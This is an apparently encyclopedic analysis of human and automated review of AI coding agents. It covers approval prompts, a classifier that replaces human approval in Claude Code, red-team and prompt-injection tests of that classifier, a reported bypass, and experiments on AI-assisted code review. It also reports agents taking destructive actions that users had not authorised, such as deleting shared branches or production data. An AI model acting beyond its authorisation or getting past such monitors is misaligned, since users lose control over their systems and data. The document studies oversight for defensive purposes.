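# Human review of language-model output in engineering: when models advise and when they replace human work

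## What it means to treat a model's output as a recommendation

Human review of language-model output means that a person checks what a model has produced before, or sometimes after, an organisation relies on it. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to an instruction. In engineering, that text may be source code, a test, a fault diagnosis or an analysis. Models now write much of engineering organisations' code, and organisations differ widely in how much of it a person reads.

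A model's output is a recommendation, or advisory, when it has no effect until a person with the authority to reject it accepts it. For example, a model's comment that a loop in an engineer's code may never end is a recommendation if the engineer decides what to do about it, but a decision if it automatically stops the code from going into use. The label describes the process around the model and has little to do with how good the model is.

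### How a software change reaches users

A change is a proposed edit to a codebase, the shared source code from which an organisation builds its software. GitHub, a service that hosts code, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. Google Cloud has published a full account of the steps its changes go through. Many smaller organisations skip some of these steps, but the order is typical.

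An engineer writes the code, along with automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. The tests run while the engineer works and again before anyone else looks at the code. The change then goes through code review, in which a person or program other than the author examines it. The reviewer reads the altered lines and the test results and leaves comments, and the author revises until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google asks for three approvals: one from another engineer who finds the code correct and understandable, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone with a company qualification in the programming language. Often one person gives all three. The author can then merge the change, which means accepting it into the shared codebase (Meta says "land"). The tests run once more, and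 a failure blocks the merge.

Google Cloud releases merged code in waves, starting with a few machines. Some of these serve as canaries. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Software compares the canaries with machines that still run the old version, and a bad result pauses the release or rolls it back. The whole process typically takes a week. If trouble appears later, engineers can revert the change, which means undoing it after the merge. At Google Cloud, the releasing team rolls back a change before investigating the problem. Most of these steps exist to prevent or shorten production incidents, which are failures in a live system that affect users or the business.

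Human review is therefore one of several filters, and the harm a reviewer's mistake does depends on the filters that come after it. If a reviewer misses a change that slows down a web page, a canary release will probably catch it, but reverting a change that leaked a password doesn't make the password secret again.

### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work with tools, such as editing files and running commands. In code review, it acts as the author of a change. GitHub's Copilot agent makes its edits on a separate branch, a working copy of the code, and Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that it does not merge them automatically. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a codebase requires approvals, the person who assigned the agent the task cannot supply one when reviewing its work, so someone else must.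 This rule extends the older principle that the author of a change should not approve it, by treating the person who assigned the task as the author.

While writing code, an agent may also read a file of passwords, install a package or delete a folder, and these actions may not appear in the finished change. Many tools therefore ask for action approval, in which a person accepts or rejects a step before the agent takes it. This check is separate from code review, and care in one does not seem to carry over to the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. These are self-reports from volunteers, and approving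 a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible. But only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble checking afterwards.

Requiring a person's approval slows work down. By default, GitHub's automated workflows, which include tests, do not run on Copilot's changes until someone clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to secrets. In March 2026, GitHub made this approval optional because waiting for it delayed feedback on whether the agent's code worked (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

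### Degrees of human involvement

Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step.

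For engineering review, what matters most is whether a person acts before or after the output takes effect. In order of decreasing human involvement, the arrangements are:

1. The model suggests and a person does the work. An engineer asks for likely causes of a crash, reads the list and writes the fix.
2. A person approves before anything takes effect. An agent writes the fix, which waits until a reviewer accepts it.
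3. A person reviews afterwards. The fix merges once the tests pass, and an engineer reads it the next day.
4. People see only risky or sampled cases. Software sorts changes into risk tiers, classes set by predicted harm that determine how much human review each change gets, and most low-risk changes merge unread.
5. No person looks. Tests, and perhaps a second model, settle the matter.

A model's output is advisory only when the model makes suggestions or a person must approve its changes before they take effect. A person who reviews changes afterwards can only undo them, which is nearly as good when undoing is easy and almost worthless when a change has erased customer records. With risk tiers, the output is advisory for the changes that reach a person and binding for the others. An organisation that uses risk tiers has also handed over the earlier decision about which changes count as risky.

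Selective review is older than language models. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* describes tools that make the same mechanical edit in thousands of places. One expert, the "global approver", is responsible for all the edits but reads only the anomalies, because software approves those that match the expected pattern. Google reports that this scales very well. But the expert knows what every edit should look like, and the edits are meant to preserve the program's behaviour. Neither is assured when a language model writes code for a new feature.

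A single setting can turn a model's recommendation into an approval that counts toward merging code. Every Copilot review since September 2026 has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). By default, this assessment does not count toward the approvals required to merge. An administrator can let Copilot submit approvals that do count, and can limit this to chosen files. If only one approval is required, a change written by an agent can then be merged without any person having read it. Even without this setting, agent-written changes often go unreviewed or are reviewed mainly by other agents, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found.

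### The right to reject and actual scrutiny

Software can give a person the right to reject a model's output, but scrutiny requires someone to read the output, understand it and compare it with what the organisation wanted. A person can therefore approve output without reviewing it. Aalto University's course text *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* usefully distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority.

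At Google, the owners of each part of the codebase could refuse mechanical edits, but they trusted the engineers behind the tools and gave the edits only a cursory look. Google eventually stopped asking owners to review these edits unless it needed their knowledge of the code. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

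A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful person would accept nearly all of them too. To measure how carefully reviewers check, someone has to plant outputs known to be bad and count how many the reviewers catch.

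Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into commission, where people follow wrong advice, and omission, where they miss what the machine did not flag. An engineer makes an error of commission by merging a faulty fix because the model's explanation reads well, and an error of omission by checking only the lines a model has marked and missing a bug just below them. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Explanations can make the bias worse, while asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces it.

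Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. For example, an engineer reads the first ten commands an agent submits but approves the fiftieth, which deletes a database, without reading it. Automation bias can affect the first request, whereas fatigue grows with the number of requests, so sending fewer should reduce fatigue more than bias.

### Augmentation, synergy and substitution

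Whether a reviewer adds anything depends on what the reviewed result is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. Augmentation means that a person with a model does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either alone. If an engineer finds six of ten bugs alone and eight with a model's help, there is augmentation. There is also synergy if the model alone finds seven, but not if it finds nine, because the pair then finds one bug fewer than the model alone. Substitution means that a model reduces human effort by doing work a person would otherwise have done, as when a team lets a model write the routine tests that an engineer used to write.

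In experiments, people working with AI often outperform people working alone (augmentation), but it is uncommon for the pair to outperform whichever is better alone (synergy). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two. The experiments vary enormously, so neither average predicts the result for a particular engineering team.

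The 2024 review describes two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When classifying bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If that holds for code, a reviewer whose knowledge of the system makes them better than the model at the task will improve the result, and one whose weaker knowledge makes them worse at it will sometimes reject good work.

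### When human review pays

A simple rule brings these quantities together. Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from each error that gets through. Let *r* be the cost of one review, *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and *w* the cost of a wrong rejection. Without review, errors cost *e·L* per output on average. With review, the missed errors still cost *e·*(1 − *c*)*·L*, and the organisation also pays *r* for the reviewer's time and (1 − *e*)*·f·w* for wrong rejections. Review is the cheaper course when

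*e·c·L* > *r* + (1 − *e*)*·f·w*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for software that reads financial documents. An earlier industrial version is W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule for parts arriving at a factory. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains.

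In a hypothetical case, a model errs in 2% of its changes, a missed error costs $5,000, a review costs $15, and the reviewer never rejects good work. Without review, the expected loss is $100 per change. A reviewer who catches 10% of errors saves an average of $10 per change, which is less than the review costs, while one who catches 50% saves $50. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 15%. Both reviewers have the same right to reject changes, so the difference in value comes from their catch rates.

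Wrong rejections raise the catch rate a reviewer needs to break even. If the reviewer rejects 5% of good changes at $200 each (also invented figures), review costs another $9.80 per change and the break-even catch rate rises to about 25%. That rate also rises as models make fewer errors. Even with no wrong rejections, the reviewer who catches half of all errors saves less than the review costs once the model's error rate drops below 0.6%. For changes where a missed error costs $50,000, that threshold falls to 0.06%. Using one threshold for all changes is therefore wasteful, which is an argument for risk scores of the kind Meta uses.

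In practice, *c* and *r* are hard to estimate. Fatigue lowers *c* as requests pile up, and *c* can be low from the start. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. *r* includes more than a reviewer's wages because, as *Queue & AI* (2026) argues, every minute spent on one output delays everything waiting behind it. The rule also assumes that the model will do the work and covers only whether to check it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) considers the earlier choice of whether to use the model at all. A tool is worth using if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, even when people review everything, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding.

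Weighing the time review takes against the bugs it catches leaves out some of its benefits. Google values its code reviews more for keeping code understandable as the codebase grows than for catching bugs, and it also values them for spreading knowledge among engineers. A team that stops reading its changes may lose nothing measurable for a year and then find that nobody understands the system well enough to repair it.

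A model's output also comes without a person who is accountable for it. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of respondents described asking for things such as a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner before they would review an AI-written change. They wanted somebody who could explain and maintain the code. In licensed engineering, the law may require such a person even if calculations favor going without one.

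The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to losses that would destroy the organisation or harm other people's lives. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar disaster adds only $1,000 to the expected cost of a change. But nobody can measure an error rate that small from past changes, and an organisation destroyed by the disaster cannot benefit from the savings on the other 999,999. For actions with broad external consequences, the Aalto course advises that the system prepare a recommendation and a person take the final step.

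## Approving an agent's commands one at a time: the Claude Code study

It is easier to measure how well people check an agent's commands than how well they check its code, because people answer each request with yes or no and an experimenter can easily plant a bad command. Anthropic ran such an experiment on Claude Code in 2026 and cited the result when it stopped asking most users to approve commands.

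### From permission prompts to a classifier

Claude Code can read and edit a developer's files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its original default was to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. Developers who tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do. They could also start Claude Code with a setting that skips every prompt and leaves no protection.

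Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, is a compromise between the two. A second language model, called the classifier, allows or blocks actions in place of the user. File reads and searches run immediately because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, since the developer can inspect and undo them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

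The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and either confirms the block or lifts it. In both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. It also removes the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong excuse cannot sway the verdict.

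The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one of the company's examples, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

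On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. By December, interactive terminal sessions on any plan started in auto mode if the software was up to date, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users and administrators can still choose manual approval. For everyone else, the agent's commands take effect without a person accepting them, so they are no longer recommendations.

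### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

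The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Anthropic gives only these figures, but the number of commands both blocked and the number both allowed can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
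| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person checking alongside the classifier would therefore have added 6 catches, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Nobody caught the remaining 110.

Six is also fewer than expected if the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They caught 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers missed most of the commands that the classifier had missed. Under the cost rule in the previous section, reading a prompt takes the same effort with or without a classifier, but with one it prevents about a twenty-fourth as many errors (6 instead of 143). However,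 Anthropic does not give the number of distinct dangerous commands. If there were only a few, one or two that both tended to miss could account for the overlap.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved commands quickly from the start. In any case, fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts would not have been enough to make them good reviewers.

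### Would developers at work do better?

The testers had little reason to care because they were not working on their own projects. Someone who knows the environment exists only for a study may sensibly approve a command they would refuse on a company server. A developer whose own database is at risk might catch far more than 13.6%.

Two features of the study, however, would make reviewers more likely to catch the planted command than a real one. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas real ones can look ordinary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted 31 involving a prompt that showed the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.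 In 80 of the reports, including some of those 31, the user had told the agent to stop asking. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can show how prompts fail but not how often.

Surveys don't measure catch rates either, but they do cover people whose mistakes have real consequences. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of careful code reviewers still often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among all respondents, the share who often did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

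Of the respondents who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and for how long respondents had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unreviewed approvals than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not make up for it with other safeguards.

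The survey is weak evidence about causes because it recorded self-reported habits at a single moment and did not cover which commands developers had already allowed their agents to run without asking. Still, it gives little support to the hope that real stakes are enough to make people read approval prompts. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) less often approved four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check and that previews of what a command will change could do the same, but they leave the previews for others to test.

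Approval also seems to rise with repetition in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same codebases fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. They may have correctly learned that the agents' work was good. Reviewing a finished change is also a different task from approving a command.

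Many Claude Code users had stopped relying on permission prompts before Anthropic did. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any code in a general-purpose language such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. For those users, the alternative to the classifier was no check at all, so it doesn't have to outperform a careful human to be an improvement.

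Anthropic's commercial interest is a further reason for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. A vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the study, built the product the study favoured and wrote the account. A modest bias could not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the exact figure for people is less certain because it depends on who the testers were and what they thought was at stake.

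### What the classifier gets wrong

Every planted command was dangerous, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment did not measure how often the classifier or people block safe actions.

In an earlier test, in March 2026, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions, while the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. After a wrong block, the agent tries another route, which usually takes one more attempt.

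The trade-off for that low rate is that the classifier misses more dangerous actions. Anthropic also collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions, each going beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter missed 6.6% of them, and the full two-stage classifier missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, an instruction to clean up a pull request does not cover overwriting the shared history of the code.

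These 52 actions probably resemble everyday problems more closely than an obviously dangerous command planted in a test does. Some were included because an employee refused them, so attentive people can catch such actions. In March, Anthropic likewise distinguished careful reviewers from other users, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully.

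Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier in response to tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

Another outside test covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards switched on, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these attacks closely, agreed on his weblog that auto mode is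 better than constant approval prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about injection. Willison reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that an outside researcher later got past the classifier.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

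Users could choose whether to use auto mode at the time, so comparing the two groups does not show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and people who followed such advice would have had more live databases within the agent's reach.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. In an invented example, ten of every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in either mode. If the systems flag 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the auto mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged. It would be better to compare harm per session just before and just after August 14, when the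 new default changed the mode for many people at once, regardless of the work they were doing.

### Do people check plans better than commands?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. In plan mode, Claude studies the code and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. Users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic presents the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise some requests more than others, which would suggest having people approve plans instead of individual commands.

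The two rates are hard to compare. In the symbols of the previous section, the share of requests that a person rejects is *e·c* + (1 − *e*)*·f*, the errors caught plus the good outputs turned away. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.1% of commands. Nearly all of the 3% that users reject would then be safe commands rejected for other reasons, and we could learn almost nothing from the rate about how many dangerous commands users catch. Developers have far more reasons to object to a plan. It may be based on a misreading of the request, do too much, or take an approach they find ugly.

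According to Anthropic, a user who does not accept a plan selects "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change, so many of the rejections are probably requests for a revision. The 39% shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but finding out whether they would notice a dangerous step would require giving them deliberately bad plans.

There is still good reason to think that people are better suited to reviewing plans, because only the user knows what they want, while a classifier can recognise a destructive command about as well as anyone. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Rejecting a single command is also a clumsy way to object to an approach, because the agent may then pursue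 the same wrong goal by another route. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend that tools let people reject an action separately from a whole approach.

The trouble is what people do once they have approved a plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Several put real effort into planning, breaking work into small pieces and arguing with the agent about its design. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

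- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations and its summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar to them, and one trusted it more when a second agent agreed.

The first shortcut most weakens the case for plan approval. A plan to remove unused test data may be sensible, but the agent may then delete the wrong folder, and a developer who checks the result against the plan will find nothing wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. Some are reasonable for small tasks, which these developers mostly delegated. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The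 interviews can establish that such habits exist, but not how common or harmful they are.

People also don't always judge an approach independently. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to analyse a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The trial shows that people can approve an approach, and feel that they chose it, when the agent has largely decided it. Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not an error, and the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad plan.

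Having people write rules in advance may not help either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model. On this evidence, the most plausible arrangement is for people to decide the goal and the approach while software checks the individual commands. No experiment here compares that arrangement with the alternatives, so the case for it rests on what people and software each seem suited to.

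### When the stakes are high

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if a person who handles a few requests, and knows that each one matters, is a much better reviewer than a tester clicking through dozens. That may well be true, but the study did not test it, and testers caught just 17% early in a session, which suggests that keeping the number of prompts small won't be enough alone. The reviewer probably also needs to see what the command will change, and to have the time and knowledge to judge it.

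The return to manual approval after repeated blocks depends on the same assumption. The requests that reach the user then are more likely than usual to be dangerous, so each is more worth reading, and the user has not spent the session approving harmless ones. But someone who left the agent to work alone may come back with little idea of what it was doing. Anthropic has not published how often users catch dangerous requests in this situation.

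Auto mode still keeps one human check. According to Anthropic, the classifier by default blocks Claude from merging a change that no person has approved and from approving its own changes. Someone is therefore supposed to read a change before it is merged, even if nobody read the commands that produced it.

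## Models as code reviewers: effects on human reviewers and the record on GitHub

The person who decides whether to merge a change now usually has a model's comments to read as well as the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, of whom 93% had seen an AI bot comment on a change they were reviewing and 82% had used AI for review. These comments are only recommendations. Anthropic's Code Review product posts such comments, while Meta's automated reviewer can approve some low-risk changes by itself.

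A model's comments could help a reviewer find more bugs or finish sooner. They could also draw the reviewer's attention to the lines the model marked and away from the rest, a form of automation bias that can lead to errors of omission.

### An experiment with planted defects

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested these possibilities on 29 developers. All but one were working professionals, and the group had programmed for 11 years on average. The study used six small programs for the reviews, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a to-do list, each with a Java and a Python version. The versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and Tufano and colleagues planted 48 defects across them. About seven in ten defects made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The rest made it do the wrong thing, such as converting a number to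 base 8 where the program needed base 16. None crashed the program, because an author would normally fix a crash before asking for a review.

Each developer did up to three reviews, with a different program and a different condition each time:

- In the manual condition, the developer had only the code.
- In the GPT-4 condition, the developer started from a review that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add others.
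- In the complete condition, the developer started from a list of every planted defect. Tufano and colleagues wrote the list and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers that software had generated it.

The comparison covers 24 reviews per condition, on the same programs.

| | Manual | GPT-4 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
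| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's help made the reviews longer but no better at catching the planted defects. The additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found without GPT-4 averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's low-rated comments called a method's logic sound and suggested adding explanatory comments. The raters agreed only loosely, although they gave opposite ratings to just 5% of the issues.

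Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments also tended to comment on the same parts of the code. Their reviews covered about as many lines on average as manual reviews, but together covered fewer distinct lines. On one program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues on lines that no other reviewer in their group mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised three such issues. If a change needs more than one approval, a second reviewer therefore adds less when both have read the same model's comments. Some of this overlap is automatic, because reviewers who keep the same comments mention the same lines. The counts also exclude any lines that reviewers read without commenting on them.

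The planted defects are better evidence that attention narrowed. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average, and the reviewers who received those reviews ended up with 50%, the same as reviewers with no help. If people had searched as thoroughly as before and their misses were unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have found half of the 58% that GPT-4 missed, for a total of 71%. A realistic estimate would be lower, because the defects GPT-4 missed were probably harder than average for people too, but the reviewers found hardly any of those defects.

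These estimates are rough because there were so few reviews. Tufano and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had almost no effect on the odds of finding a given defect, but their data are compatible with anything from halving those odds to doubling them. The differences in time were not statistically significant either, and 13 of the 72 timings were unusable. The experiment gives no sign that GPT-4's comments saved reviewers time, but it doesn't show that they slowed reviewers down.

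Reviewers in the complete condition kept practically every comment on the list, which shows that people take good advice. They still spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 in the manual condition. Every comment on the list was correct, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have rejected wrong ones.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see a model's comments. This doesn't save time, but the model's findings then supplement a search the reviewer has already done.

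### Does the result hold for newer models?

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would find many more of the planted defects. Judging roughly from the complete condition, reviewers would report most of what such a model found and would still spend time checking it. It is less clear whether they would keep looking for the few defects it missed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which measures how well review agents detect bugs, still relies on Tufano and colleagues for controlled evidence about human reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for experiments on whether reviewers check a model's output before acting on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists automation bias and fatigue among the topics that still need controlled studies.

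Later evidence does support the finding about time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a controlled trial at Meta in late 2024 in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-proposed fixes, because the reviewers felt obliged to check them. Hiding the fixes behind a click removed the delay. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviews, although people with too much to review may be more likely to use AI.

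Developers may not like the order that Tufano and colleagues recommend. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish company: one that showed a model's review at the start, and one that answered developers' questions on request. Developers mostly preferred to have the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Starting from the model's review is convenient because it shows reviewers where to begin, but that may also make it risky.

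Models and people also tend to comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also discussed testing, asked for help understanding the change and shared knowledge. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 proposed about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers had on the same 240 pull requests, but raised only 10% of the issues the humans had raised. A newer model would presumably raise more of those issues, but it still couldn't raise one that depends on something only the team knows.

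Developers ignore most review comments from models, or did until recently. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments from people led to a change in the code, while the rate for valid AI comments ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool. AI comments led to changes more often when they were short, included code and pointed to a specific place, and when the tool ran only at a developer's request. Ignored comments do no direct harm, but someone still has to read them.

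### Reviewing as a deciding task

Tufano and colleagues studied one task with one model, whereas *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. These gave 370 comparisons between people with AI and whichever of the two was better alone. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, which is augmentation in the terms used earlier. There was no synergy, since they scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

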